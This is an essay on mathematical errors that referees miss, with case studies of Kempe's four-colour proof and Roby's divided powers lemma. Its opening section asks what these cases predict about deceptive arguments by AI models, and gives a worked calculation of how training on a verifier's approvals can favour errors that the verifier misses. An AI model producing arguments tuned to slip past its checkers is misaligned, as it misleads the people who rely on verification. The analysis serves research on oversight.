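# Errors that expert reviewers miss, and what they predict about deceptive reasoning by AI models

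## How experts check an argument, and why AI makes their misses matter

In peer review, experts read a piece of research before a journal publishes it and decide whether to believe its argument. Mathematicians call these experts referees, and most other sciences call them reviewers. Wrong arguments get through in mathematics and other fields, and some have stayed in print for decades while other researchers built on them.

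These old failures are newly relevant because AI models now write long technical arguments in large numbers. Developers often train models by rewarding output that some judge accepts, which may push a model towards arguments whose flaws the judge misses. There are still few well-documented cases of models producing such arguments, so it is natural to ask what we can predict from the many human arguments that experts wrongly accepted.

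### Proofs and what goes wrong in them

A proof is a chain of reasoning from statements mathematicians already accept to a new one, the theorem. Long proofs are built from smaller parts, such as lemmas and case analyses. A lemma is a smaller result that the author proves, or cites from someone else's work, on the way to the main one. A case analysis splits a claim into situations that together cover every possibility and settles each one separately, so it fails if the author leaves one out.

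We can prove the claim that n² + n is even for every whole number n by checking two cases. If n is even, n² is also even, and two even numbers add up to an even number. If n is odd, n² is also odd, by the lemma that odd times odd is odd, and two odd numbers add up to an even number. Every whole number is even or odd, so the proof is complete.

An author who types "n² is even" in the second case, but plainly means "odd", has made a slip that any reader can correct. An author who uses the lemma without proving or citing it has left a gap, which is a step that the text does not justify, whether or not anyone can repair it. Here the repair takes one line. An author who treats only the even numbers and stops has a wrong proof of a true theorem. A false theorem is worse, because no proof of it can be correct, however convincing it looks. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every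 whole number n from 0 upwards is true for the first forty values but fails at n = 40, where the result is 41 × 41.

The last two failures call for different checks. A single counterexample is enough to disprove a false theorem. A true theorem has no counterexamples, so if its proof is wrong, someone has to find the bad step by reading. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects cases of both and concludes that wrong proofs of true theorems are much more common, though Branwen admits the evidence is anecdotal. In one anecdote, David Hilbert's German publishers hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct his collected papers. She worked on them for three years and was able to repair every mistake without major changes to the theorems, except in one late paper that nobody could fix.

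When a published proof turns out to be wrong, sometimes nobody knows whether the theorem is false too. Bernstein's *Proof errors* is a dated list of such proofs. It includes a theorem that Semyon Alesker published in the *Annals of Mathematics* in 1999 and retracted in 2007, saying he did not know whether it was true. It also includes a 1961 theorem by Jan-Erik Roos that many people knew and used before Amnon Neeman published a counterexample in 2002.

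Gaps are harder to judge than outright mistakes, because mathematicians leave steps out on purpose. *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2023) explains that a proof with every detail written down would be too long for other mathematicians to take in, so omitting routine steps is accepted. Nearly every published proof therefore has gaps in the strict sense, but a gap matters only if a competent reader could not fill it. The alternative is a formal proof, which *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. In practice a computer does the checking, which requires rewriting the ordinary proof in a language such as Lean. This rewriting is called formalization, and journals have not traditionally required it.

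### What a journal asks of a referee

Journals ask referees to assess correctness but do not hold them responsible for it. The European Mathematical Society's *Code of Practice for Mathematical Publication* (2025) says referees should try to validate a manuscript's correctness, significance, novelty and clarity, but leaves final responsibility with the authors. The International Mathematical Union's *Best Current Practices for Mathematics Journals* (2021) divides responsibility the same way.

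Greiffenhagen interviewed 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, about how refereeing works. Editors would ideally like a referee to check every line, but they accept one who feels confident that the paper is right. One interviewee gave the author 100% of the responsibility for correctness and the referee another 85%, knowing that the total exceeded 100%. Greiffenhagen also cites a survey of 13 editors by Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove, in which only half expected referees to check all the details of a proof.

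The interviewees estimated that refereeing a paper takes eight to ten hours on average. Some had spent 50 hours on one, and one recalled refereeing for about six weeks and doing no other work. Because refereeing takes so much work, editors usually ask for only one report on correctness. The International Mathematical Union recommends at least three because referees sometimes make mistakes.

Authors wait much longer than ten hours for a decision. At the *Journal of the London Mathematical Society*, the time from submission to acceptance fell from 321 days in 2023 to 265 in 2025, according to the London Mathematical Society's *BLMS and JLMS*. Some journals are quicker. Communications in Mathematics' *Statistics* gives a median of 102 days for 2025. The American Mathematical Society (2005) requires its editors to explain the delay and offer withdrawal if they have not reached a decision after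 twelve months. Reading can account for very little of this time, so a long wait does not indicate a thorough check.

Referees rarely find a mistake that destroys a result. More often they report a step they cannot follow, and the author has to show that it works. When Andrew Wiles submitted his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the referee Nick Katz sent him a stream of questions that Wiles answered easily, until one exposed a fundamental flaw. Katz had missed the same flaw earlier, while listening to Wiles lecture on the proof. Neither man could have known in advance which question was the serious one. Wiles later repaired the proof with Richard Taylor. In another case, an interviewee and a colleague both thought a paper was wrong, but after weeks of work they still had not found the mistake.

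Acceptance by a journal tells a reader that at least one competent person probably looked at the argument and did not object. As one interviewee said, "being published in a journal is not a certificate for correctness". Nearly all of the editors still trusted published papers more than unrefereed ones. They also thought that mistakes usually come to light later, when someone (often the author) tries to use the result. Errors are therefore more likely to be found in important papers than in obscure ones, but finding them can be slow because, as Geist and colleagues note, mathematicians cite published results without checking the proofs in detail.

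This system was short of referees before AI models could write publishable mathematics. Craven's *Where will all the papers go?* (2026) reports that the number of new mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv rose 56%, from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August, while the number of qualified referees did not grow to match. Then on 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts presenting full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Benjamin Friedman, Proofs and Prompts, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models worked for about three hours on average per result. Refereeing the manuscripts, with one referee spending eight to ten hours on each, would take between 5,800 and 7,200 hours, or three to four years of full-time work for one person.

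In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) call the release industrial pollution. The two computer scientists have argued since 1979 that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticism and reuse, and that this process depends on limited human attention. Their language is heated, but they are right that people have too little attention to check so much material, at least until machines do much of the checking.

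### Lamport's count of George Bergman's reviews

The best-known hand count of errors that get past reviewers is a small one by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport. In *Some Data on the Frequency of Errors in Mathematics Papers*, Lamport (2022) examined the reviews that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley, had written for *Mathematical Reviews*, which covers papers after publication. Lamport describes Bergman as one of the few reviewers there who read the papers carefully.

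Of Bergman's first 51 reviews, 17 reported an error that Lamport judged serious. Eight of those 17 papers had a wrong result, two of them because the author had relied on another paper in which Bergman had also found an error. The proportions were similar in the full set of 84 reviews, where 28 papers (a third) had a serious error but only 11 (about one in eight) had an incorrect result.

Lamport himself mixed up those two fractions. In *Errors in Proofs* (2019), he apologised for having said in talks over the previous ten years that about a third of published papers contain incorrect theorems, when he should have said incorrect proofs or theorems.

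The count rests on one careful reader in one field, ring theory, and the papers were not a random sample. Lamport himself judged which errors were serious and which were trivial. He takes some comfort from having classified the first 51 reviews twice, about 25 years apart, with the same total. But on the second pass he could not decide about one review and counted it as error-free to match the earlier number, so the agreement is a little weaker than it looks. Machine audits now cover far more papers. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Tim Gehrunger, Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes one in which a model searched for counterexamples to main theorems and reported major errors in about 6% of 656 papers. That figure is hard to compare with Lamport's because the test is so different.

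Even a larger set of papers would not reveal the miss rate, the share of errors of a given kind that a given checker fails to notice. Bergman's finds are surviving errors, meaning errors that were still in the text after expert review, and calculating the miss rate also requires knowing how many errors the referees caught. Suppose, for simplicity, that each flawed paper had one error. If referees stopped 17 other flawed papers while letting through the 17 that Bergman found, their miss rate was 50%. If they stopped 170, it was 9%. Lamport's data are consistent with either rate. (Bergman presumably missed some errors too, which would raise both figures.) Some experimenters therefore use planted errors, which they put into a text themselves so that they know exactly how many there are to find.

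### Honest errors and deceptive arguments

Lamport counted a statement as an error only if the author believed it to be correct. As far as anyone can tell, most errors in mathematics are honest in this sense. None of Greiffenhagen's interviewees suggested that authors deliberately leave gaps in the hope of getting away with them. A few had met junior authors who were not fully convinced of their own results and wanted a referee to settle the matter, and editors cannot directly see an author's doubts. Still, editors and referees generally assume that the author was trying to get the proof right.

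A prover is the person or model that produces an argument, and a verifier is the person, model or program that judges whether it is correct. A deceptive argument is a wrong argument that a prover produces, or that some process selects, because a verifier will accept it. Because this definition depends on why the argument was produced or selected, the same faulty line could be an honest error in one paper and part of a deceptive argument in another. A reader with only the text might not be able to tell which it is.

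A model can learn to write deceptive arguments without planning to. During training, the model writes many arguments, a verifier judges them, and the model is adjusted to write more like the ones the verifier accepted. In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 arguments. Forty are correct, 50 contain a type of error that the verifier misses 10% of the time, and 10 contain a type that it misses 80% of the time. The verifier accepts all 40 correct arguments, 5 of the 50 and 8 of the 10. The errors that are harder to detect are therefore in only 10 of the 60 flawed arguments written, but in 8 of the 13 accepted.

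In the next round, the model writes arguments in the proportions that the verifier accepted, and the verifier judges them again. A kind of argument that starts with weight w and passes at rate a has weight w × aᵏ after k rounds. After two rounds, the weights are 40 for correct arguments, 0.5 for easy errors and 6.4 for hard ones. The share of wrong arguments has dropped from 60% to about 15%, but nearly every error the model still makes is one the verifier is bad at detecting.

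On a harder problem the result can be much worse. If only 1 argument in 100 is correct at the start, while 79 contain an error that is easy to see and 20 contain one that is hard to see, then after two rounds almost nine in ten of the accepted arguments contain a hard-to-see error. Real training is messier and changes a model gradually, so this calculation shows only the direction in which training pushes the model. But the calculation doesn't depend on what the model wants or believes. The model need never state an intention to mislead, so someone who searched its written reasoning for one might find nothing.

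There are many documented cases of human error but few of deceptive argument by AI models. How far can the human cases substitute for the AI ones as evidence?

The errors that expert reviewers miss can plausibly predict, up to a point, which deceptive arguments by AI models they would miss. A miss depends partly on the reader, and the same reader may check both kinds of argument. Journals also weakly select for errors that are hard to catch, as a deceptive model would, because every published error has already got past someone. Bernstein quotes the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky as saying that hardly anyone checks a technical argument in detail when it comes from a trusted author, is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. Apart from the trust in the author, this would apply equally to an argument written by a model.

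On the other hand, an honest author's errors are ones the author could not see, and authors and referees have much the same education. A model may make errors that no trained mathematician would make, and it can receive thousands of verdicts from a verifier, which may itself be a model, while an author receives one report. In the audit that Gehrunger describes, the rate of major errors fell to 1.5% among papers from August and September 2026, when over a quarter of new papers acknowledged using AI. In his Proofs and Prompts post, he says a likely explanation is that authors had already run an AI check and fixed what it found. He adds that models may also have a harder time finding errors in AI-generated arguments. If this difficulty accounts for much of the drop, the mistakes that human referees miss will be a poor guide to what a machine verifier misses.

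## A possibility left out of Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem

A reader with no training in mathematics can follow all of one famous error that experts missed. It is in a proof of the four-colour theorem published in 1879 by Alfred Kempe, a London barrister who had studied mathematics under Arthur Cayley at Cambridge. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane or a globe so that regions with a common border have different colours. Each region has to be in one piece, and regions that meet only at a point may share a colour. The theorem is true, but Kempe's proof is wrong, and it stood for eleven years.

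### The smallest map that needs five colours

Mathematicians now usually turn the map into a graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by lines (edges). Each region becomes a vertex, and an edge joins two vertices when their regions share a border. The graph is planar, meaning it can be drawn without edges crossing. Colouring the map then means colouring the vertices so that neighbours (vertices joined by an edge) have different colours.

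Suppose the theorem is false. Then some planar graphs need five colours, and we can pick one with the fewest vertices. Every planar graph with fewer vertices needs at most four colours. Kempe tried to show that this smallest counterexample also needs only four, which would be a contradiction.

Kempe started from a vertex with at most five neighbours. Such a vertex always exists because of Euler's formula, v − e + f = 2, which holds for any connected planar graph with v vertices, e edges and f faces (the areas between the edges, including the outside). Each face has at least three edges around it and each edge borders at most two faces, so 3f ≤ 2e. Putting this into the formula gives e ≤ 3v − 6. If every vertex had six or more neighbours, the graph would have at least 3v edges, which is too many. Rutherford (2026) writes in *The Four Colour Theorem at Fifty* that every approach to the problem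 from 1879 to 1976 used these inequalities.

Kempe removes this vertex, which we call Z. The remaining graph is smaller, so it has a four-colouring. He then puts Z back, uncoloured. If its neighbours use three colours or fewer, Z can take one that is left. The only difficult case is when Z has four or five neighbours that use all four colours between them.

### Swapping colours along a chain

Kempe aimed to recolour part of the graph so that one colour no longer appeared among Z's neighbours. A red-green chain, now called a Kempe chain, consists of a red vertex, its green neighbours, their red neighbours, and so on until there are no new vertices to add. Swapping red and green throughout the chain leaves a valid colouring, because every vertex next to the chain but outside it is blue or yellow.

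Suppose Z has four neighbours, A, B, C and D, in that order around it, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. If the red-green chain from A does not reach C, swapping its colours turns A green and leaves C green, so Z can be red. If the chain does reach C, it forms a closed loop with Z that has B on one side and D on the other. The blue-yellow chain from B cannot cross that loop to reach D, so swapping its colours turns B yellow and Z can be blue. This part of the proof is correct and uses only one swap in either case.

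With five neighbours, one colour appears twice. If the two neighbours that share it are next to each other, an argument much like the last one works. In the hard arrangement, as Dirac gives it in the 1963 obituary *Percy John Heawood*, A is blue, B is red, C is green, D is yellow and E is red.

Kempe first looked for a single swap. If the blue-green chain from A does not reach C, swapping it turns A green and frees blue for Z. If the blue-yellow chain from A does not reach D, swapping it turns A yellow and again frees blue. That leaves the case in which both chains get through, and each of them then acts as a barrier:

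- The blue-green chain from A to C cuts B off from D, so the red-yellow chain from B does not reach D.
- The blue-yellow chain from A to D cuts E off from C, so the red-green chain from E does not reach C.

Kempe swapped the colours on the red-yellow chain from B and on the red-green chain from E. This should turn B yellow and E green, leaving no red around Z, so Z could be red and the proof would be complete.

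Either swap is valid alone. But the swap at E depends on the blue-yellow barrier between E and C, and the swap at B turns some yellow vertices red. If one of those vertices is in the barrier, the swap at B breaks it.

### The failure on nine vertices

According to Weisstein's *Fritsch Graph*, the Fritsch graph, which has nine vertices and 21 edges, is one of the two smallest examples on which Kempe's method fails. In the table below, Z is the uncoloured vertex, A to E are its neighbours in order, and P, Q and R are the other three vertices. The last two columns give two readings of Kempe's instruction to make both swaps.

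| Vertex | Neighbours | Start | After the swap at B | Both original chains swapped | Swap at E redone after the swap at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Z, B, E, P, Q | blue | blue | blue | blue |
| B | Z, A, C, P | red | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| C | Z, B, D, P, R | green | green | green | red |
| D | Z, C, E, Q, R | yellow | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| E | Z, A, D, Q | red | red | green | green |
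| P | A, B, C, Q, R | yellow | red | red | green |
| Q | A, D, E, P, R | green | green | red | red |
| R | C, D, P, Q | blue | blue | blue | blue |

The starting colouring is valid and contains both barriers. A–Q–R–C alternates blue and green, and A–P–R–D alternates blue and yellow. The red-yellow chain from B contains only B and P, and the red-green chain from E contains only E and Q. Swapping the colours in both chains turns P and Q red, but P and Q are neighbours, so the colouring is no longer valid.

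A more careful reader might finish the first swap and then work out the second chain afresh. P is now red, which breaks the barrier A–P–R–D, and the red-green chain from E runs E–Q–P–C. Swapping that chain gives a valid colouring, but E turns green and C turns red, so Z still has all four colours around it. Starting with E instead fails in the same way, with D turning red. The order does matter for some other colourings of this graph. *How false is Kempe's proof of the Four Color Theorem?* (Gethner, Kallichanda and colleagues, 2009) shows one in which the swaps fail in one order and succeed in the other.

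The graph itself is easy to colour with four colours. For example, B, E and R can be blue, Z and Q red, A and C green, and D and P yellow. So the example refutes a step of the proof but does not refute the theorem.

This graph is not a smallest counterexample, and a smallest counterexample would have no vertices with only four neighbours, as B, E and R have here. These facts do not defend Kempe's proof, because its five-neighbour step uses neither. The method also fails on a graph without such vertices, found by Alfred Errera in 1921, which has 17 vertices, all with five or six neighbours. *Intensive use of computing resources for dominations in grids* (2020) concludes from Errera's graph that the proof cannot be fixed. This seems right about the double swap, but too strong if it means the whole approach, since the eventual proof kept most of it.

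### Who accepted the proof, and how it fell

Several good mathematicians were involved in publishing the paper. *Arthur Cayley FRS and the four-colour map problem* (Crilly, 2005) reports that Cayley encouraged Kempe to publish. According to *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016), J. J. Sylvester commissioned the paper for the new *American Journal of Mathematics*. William Story, the nearest thing to a referee, read it before publication and made some simplifications. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* adds that Story then presented the proof to a meeting at Johns Hopkins University that the logician Charles Peirce attended.

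Kempe himself published two simplified versions of the proof, correcting some minor errors but leaving the fatal one, according to East Tennessee State University's *The Four-Color Theorem*. The second version interested the Edinburgh physicist Peter Guthrie Tait, who published a different proof in 1880. Tait's proof was also wrong, and *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021) notes that it too stood for eleven years.

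It is hard to know how many of these people checked the five-neighbour case closely. Dirac's evidence that the proof was accepted is mostly indirect: Cayley did not raise the problem again, and in 1890 Percy Heawood still called Kempe's argument the "now apparently recognised proof".

Heawood, a lecturer at Durham, refuted the proof with a coloured map on which the double swap fails. He explained that "though either transposition would remove a red, both may not remove both reds". According to MacTutor, Kempe himself told the London Mathematical Society about the mistake and admitted that he could not repair it. In 1896 Charles de la Vallée Poussin found the same flaw, apparently without knowing of Heawood's paper. A good reader of the time could therefore find the mistake, although news of it spread slowly.

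Much of the argument survived. In the same paper Heawood proved that five colours are enough for every map. A short proof of this uses Kempe's method: if Z has five neighbours in five different colours, the four-neighbour argument applied to four of them frees a colour with a single swap. (Heawood's own proof, as Dirac describes it, starts instead from the fact that some two of the five neighbours share no border.)

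Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They kept Kempe's plan and his chains, but replaced the five-neighbour case with well over a thousand larger arrangements of regions, which they checked with about 1,200 hours of computer time. Many mathematicians were uneasy about relying on a computer. But according to Rutherford, the parts that people checked by hand contained more errors than the parts the computer checked, though all the errors could be fixed. In 2005, Georges Gonthier finished formalizing the whole proof in Coq, a proof-checking program.

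### Why a competent reader misses it

Part of the explanation is how Kempe wrote the paper. Sipka points out in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* (2002) that Kempe's paper is nearly all prose, which makes the argument hard to verify. Its 16 diagrams are simple and mostly illustrate definitions, and none shows the method applied to a map of any complexity.

But a clearer paper could have contained the same error. A referee checking the five-neighbour case would find that Kempe had covered every case, because either at least one of the two chains from A is broken or both are unbroken. The referee would then find that the swap at B and the swap at E are each valid in the original colouring. Nothing in the text prompts a reader to check whether the swap at E is still valid after the swap at B.

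An omitted possibility is a situation that can arise and that the argument needs to deal with, but that the author never mentions. Kempe's omission is in his last case, which he should have divided again according to whether the two swapped chains touch. This kind of error is harder to notice than a case that everyone knows about but nobody has finished, such as the quasithin case in the classification of finite simple groups, because a reader can look up a known case by name.

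Trying an example often doesn't reveal the error. The double swap works perfectly on the first map where Sipka carries it out. To estimate how often the method fails, Gethner and colleagues had five groups program it independently and run it on several graphs. The programs process the vertices in an order set by their labels, so each group tried all 362,880 labellings of the Fritsch graph. Four groups found that the method failed on about 14% of the labellings. The fifth got 3.6%, a difference the authors attribute to how the groups wrote their programs or calculated the rates. On the Soifer graph, which is the Fritsch graph with one edge removed, every group's failure rate was below 2%.

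These figures count a run of the whole method as a success even if it never reaches the faulty step. They still give some idea of how hard it would have been for a sceptical reader to find the error by testing examples. At a failure rate of 14%, ten random labellings of the Fritsch graph would have exposed the problem about 78% of the time, but the reader would first have had to choose that graph. The method never fails on a graph with eight or fewer vertices, and no group saw it fail on the icosahedron, a natural choice for a test because every vertex has five neighbours.

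Because the four-colour theorem is true, a search for counterexamples to it, like those in the audit that Gehrunger describes, would have found nothing. The search has to test Kempe's claim that the two swaps always free a colour, by looking for a coloured planar graph on which they do not. A computer checking small planar graphs would find one with nine vertices.

More simply, a reader in 1879 could have made the first swap and then checked whether the second was still allowed. PlanetMath's *Kempe chain* recommends much the same precaution, swapping one chain at a time and looking at the new colouring before going on. In a general proof, that means showing that the red-green chain from E still cannot reach C after the swap at B. Kempe's only stated reason was the blue-yellow barrier, and a reader who tried to reuse it would have had to ask whether the barrier was still there.

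## A lemma taken on trust in Roby's work on divided powers

Kempe's readers had his whole argument in front of them, but readers of a modern paper usually don't, because the author cites other papers for many of the lemmas. If one of those lemmas is wrong, or the author misquotes it, someone who checks only the steps on the page will probably miss the error. In 2024 two mathematicians found a misquoted lemma in Norbert Roby's 1965 paper on divided powers, a subject that number theorists rely on heavily.

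### Powers divided by factorials

The fraction xⁿ/n!, where n! means 1 × 2 × … × n, appears throughout calculus. But many number systems that algebraists use do not allow division by every whole number. In arithmetic modulo 3, which keeps only remainders after division by 3, 3 equals 0, so it is impossible to divide by 3 or by 3! = 6. Divided powers are operations that replace xⁿ/n! in such systems and obey the same rules. Henri Cartan introduced them in the 1950s for use in topology.

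The ordinary fraction xⁿ/n! sometimes works even when 1/n! does not exist. In the system of fractions with odd denominators, 1/2 does not exist, but xⁿ/n! belongs to the system whenever x is even, because n! has fewer factors of 2 than 2ⁿ. For example, 2⁴/4! = 16/24 = 2/3. *Formalizing Polynomial Laws and the Universal Divided Power Algebra* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025) gives a closely related example.

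In other systems the divided powers have to be new elements. We can start with a variable T and add symbols T^[2], T^[3], ... to stand for T²/2!, T³/3! and so on. The rules for multiplying them come from the ordinary fractions. Since T × T²/2 = 3 × T³/6, we require T × T^[2] = 3T^[3]. Modulo 3, the right-hand side is 0 but T^[3] is not, so no division could produce T^[3] from T.

The new symbols make it possible to integrate. Normally the integral of T² is T³/3, which does not exist modulo 3. But T² = 2T^[2], and the derivative of T^[3] is T^[2], so 2T^[3] is an integral of T².

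Geometers needed this for cohomology, a family of methods that attach algebraic invariants to a geometric object. One version, de Rham cohomology, depends on knowing which expressions are derivatives of others, and it works badly modulo a prime because so many expressions have no integral. Alexander Grothendieck suggested working with divided powers instead, according to *A Formalization of Divided Powers in Lean* (Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández, 2025). Pierre Berthelot followed the suggestion by developing crystalline cohomology, which became a basic tool for studying equations modulo a prime and is one of the many tools behind Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

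### The missing conversion in Lemma 8

Berthelot's theory needs a general way to build divided powers. We start with a ring R, a system of numbers or similar objects that can be added and multiplied, and a module M, whose elements can be added to each other and multiplied by elements of R. For each x in M and each n, we introduce a symbol x^[n] and impose only the rules that divided powers must satisfy. The result is the universal divided power algebra, Γ_R(M).

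This gives divided powers of the original elements x. Roby's theorem extends them to every element of Γ_R(M) without a constant term. This is difficult to prove because we can write the same element as a sum of products in many ways. The rules give a value for its divided power from each sum, and Roby had to prove that a consistent choice exists.

In the proof of his Lemma 8, Roby changed the coefficients from R to another ring, S. He had proved in 1963 how Γ behaves under such a change:

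S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(S ⊗ M)

Here "S ⊗" means extending the coefficients from R to S, and "≅" means that the two sides have the same structure. In 1965 he misquoted his own theorem as

S ⊗ Γ_R(M) ≅ Γ_S(M)

Roby misquoted the result, forgetting to convert M on the right-hand side. He then used the misquoted version to carry divided powers over from Γ_R(M) to Γ_S(M).

We can refute the misquoted version by counting dimensions. Let R be the real numbers, and let S and M both be the complex numbers. The part of Γ built from the symbols x^[1] is a copy of the module. Since M has two dimensions over the real numbers, this part has two dimensions over the complex numbers on the left side, but only one on the right.

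So a referee could have found the mistake without knowing any cohomology. But a referee who remembered the 1963 theorem would have seen a familiar formula with one symbol missing, quoted by the person who had proved it, and would have had little reason to examine it closely.

Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández did stop, because they were formalizing the theory in Lean. Lean accepts a cited theorem only where its exact statement fits, so it would not accept the proof with the conversion missing. Kevin Buzzard, who was leading a project to formalize a modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, had suggested the work to them.

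### How the experts reacted

Mathematicians have differed in how severely they describe the error. In a December 2024 blog post, which Bernstein includes in his list, Buzzard wrote that Lemma 8 "seems to be false". In *Sur la formalisation des puissances divisées*, a talk at the Collège de France, Chambert-Loir (2025) said that the lemma's proof made no sense and that Roby's argument was a little wobbly as a result. The formalizers' later paper calls the proof "slightly inaccurate".

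Buzzard reported that every expert he spoke to was sure the proof could be fixed, because people had used crystalline cohomology so much that a real problem would have come to light. Some told him he was making a fuss about nothing. He answered that a formal proof needs the actual repair, not just confidence that one exists.

Roby had published a second, simpler proof in 1968, and Berthelot and Arthur Ogus had sketched an argument in the appendix to their 1978 book on crystalline cohomology. According to Bernstein, Buzzard alludes in his post to errors in that appendix, but Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández call the argument satisfying. Both may be right, since an appendix can contain mistakes and still have the right idea.

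The two formalizers also mended the 1965 proof, by generalizing the reasoning in a later lemma of the same paper. Their version goes roughly as follows:

1. Choose a ring of polynomials with whole-number coefficients, large enough that R is a simplified copy of it (one in which certain elements have become equal to zero).
2. Allow fractions of these polynomials. Division by n! is now possible, so xⁿ/n! provides divided powers in the ordinary way.
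3. Choose a module over the polynomial ring that has no relations between its generators and of which M is a simplified copy. Its divided power algebra sits inside the one with fractions, and taking xⁿ/n! never leads out of it.
4. Simplify back to R and M, and check that whenever an element becomes zero, its divided powers do too.

The values now come from ordinary division, so there is no need to compare the results of different calculations. But the third step uses another of Roby's theorems from 1963, which describes the divided power algebra of a module without relations. The formalizers still assumed that theorem as an axiom in their December 2025 paper. Lean had therefore checked the repair only on the assumption that the theorem was right, though this time the assumption was explicit.

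Buzzard (2025), in *Formalizing Fermat*, lists holes in old mathematics among the unexpected consequences of his project. Checking long chains of citations this way has since become much faster. In August 2026 a team at Anthropic used its model Claude to formalize a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in eleven days, with almost no human help. *FLT*, on the blog Xena, explains that this proof follows a 1995 exposition rather than the modern route Buzzard had chosen.

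### Three lemmas with other fates

An unsupported lemma is one that an argument relies on but neither the text nor its cited source correctly proves. In Roby's case, the theorem was true and had other proofs. Three other cases on Bernstein's list turned out differently.

| Result | Published | Flaw reported | What relied on it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roby's Lemma 8 | 1965 | 2024 | Roby's first proof that the universal algebra has divided powers | The theorem is true and has other proofs |
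| Baker's claim about entire functions | 1970 | 2018 | Baker's own theorem and later extensions of it | The claim is false |
| Roos's theorem on limits | 1961 | 2002 | Work by many people in homological algebra | False as stated, true with an extra condition |
| Generalized quantum Stein's lemma | 2010 | 2022 | A number of results in quantum information | True, with new proofs in 2024 |

Noel Baker's claim concerns transcendental entire functions, which are functions such as eᶻ that are smooth on the whole complex plane and are not polynomials. He assumed that if two regions of the plane have no holes and do not overlap, then for at least one of the regions, the set of points that the function sends into it must be in separate pieces.

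This is true for eᶻ, because at least one of the regions does not contain 0, and the points that eᶻ sends into that region form infinitely many separate copies of it. But after Julien Duval noticed the flaw, Lasse Rempe-Gillen and Dave Sixsmith showed in 2018 that the claim is false in general. The simple function eᶻ + z is a counterexample. A reader who tested the claim only on eᶻ, the most familiar function, would have found no error, just as someone who tried Kempe's method on the icosahedron would have found none.

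Baker had also made the claim only implicitly, while proving another theorem, so a referee had no numbered statement to question. Later authors reused the argument in generalizations, and Rempe-Gillen and Sixsmith had to summarize the affected papers.

Jan-Erik Roos's theorem gives conditions under which taking the limit of an infinite sequence of algebraic objects causes no trouble. Amnon Neeman's counterexample showed that the conditions were too weak. In 2006 Roos proved that the theorem holds in any category with a set of generators, which roughly means that a fixed collection of test objects can be used to detect every difference between maps. Many categories that algebraists use every day meet this condition, including all categories of modules. This may help explain why so many people could use the theorem for 41 years without difficulty.

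The generalized quantum Stein's lemma concerns an experimenter who has many copies of a quantum system and wants to know whether they are in one particular entangled state or in some state without entanglement. The lemma gives the fastest rate at which the chance of a certain kind of error can shrink as the number of copies grows. The original quantum Stein's lemma covers a single alternative state. Fernando Brandão and Martin Plenio extended it to a set of alternatives, and other researchers built on their result, especially to study when one form of entanglement can be converted into another and back without loss.

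In 2022 Mario Berta and six colleagues, including Brandão and Plenio, reported that the main part of the proof did not work. They did not know whether the lemma was true, and they warned that this put a number of established results in question. The question of whether the lemma was true remained open until 2024, when two new proofs appeared, one by Masahito Hayashi and Hayata Yamasaki and one by Ludovico Lami, who was among those who had reported the gap.

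### Voevodsky's explanation

Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, said that hardly anyone checks a trusted author's technical argument in detail if it looks familiar. He based this partly on his own mistakes. A reader's comment on the blog post *Proofs of false statements* summarizes the cases he gave.

In 1991 Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov published a paper on the relationship between category theory and homotopy theory. Seven years later Carlos Simpson produced a counterexample to one of its main results. But Simpson did not point to a wrong step in the proof, and Voevodsky was sure that the mistake was Simpson's. Voevodsky did not find the error in his own paper until 2013.

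Voevodsky also found a mistake in a paper he had published in 1993. The proof of a key lemma was wrong, and the lemma could not be saved as stated. By his account, several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing the mistake. In the third case, Andrei Suslin found a mistake in the first lemma of a paper by Spencer Bloch soon after publication. Nobody could fix the proof, which left nearly all of the paper's claims unsupported.

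Voevodsky's explanation fits Roby's error very well. Roby was the authority on the subject, the construction is technical, and the misquoted formula looks almost exactly like the correct one. The explanation also fits Stein's lemma, which extended a result that everyone accepted. It gives a reason why people do not look for errors, but it is a weaker guide to where the errors are. Most technical arguments by trusted authors are presumably right, and Voevodsky gave no estimate of how often they fail compared with other arguments.

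A citation can also lead readers to trust one author because they trust another. An AI model has no reputation as a mathematician, but it can cite people who have one. A verifier that recognizes the name and the general form of the theorem may not check the quoted statement against the original.

### Whether heavy use makes a lemma safer

The experts who reassured Buzzard, like the editors Greiffenhagen interviewed, expected a serious mistake to come to light as mathematicians used the result, because a false lemma eventually leads to something absurd. *Proofs of false statements* makes a similar point, that in mainstream areas people usually uncover blunders very quickly and that well-known proofs of plainly wrong statements are hard to think of. Important results also attract second proofs, as Roby's theorem did, and many people have a reason to close a gap when one appears.

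How much protection this gives depends on how people use the lemma. If each use of a false lemma independently has a 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that the error is still undetected after 200 uses is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. But if everyone uses the lemma only where it happens to be true, the chance of exposure is zero however many papers cite it. This may be why Roos's theorem lasted.

Uses of a result are often not independent either. Later authors extended Baker's result using Baker's argument, so their papers could look like further confirmation while containing the same flaw. Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández note that most arithmetic geometers treat the divided power constructions as black boxes, which is understandable because the full details take more than 100 pages.

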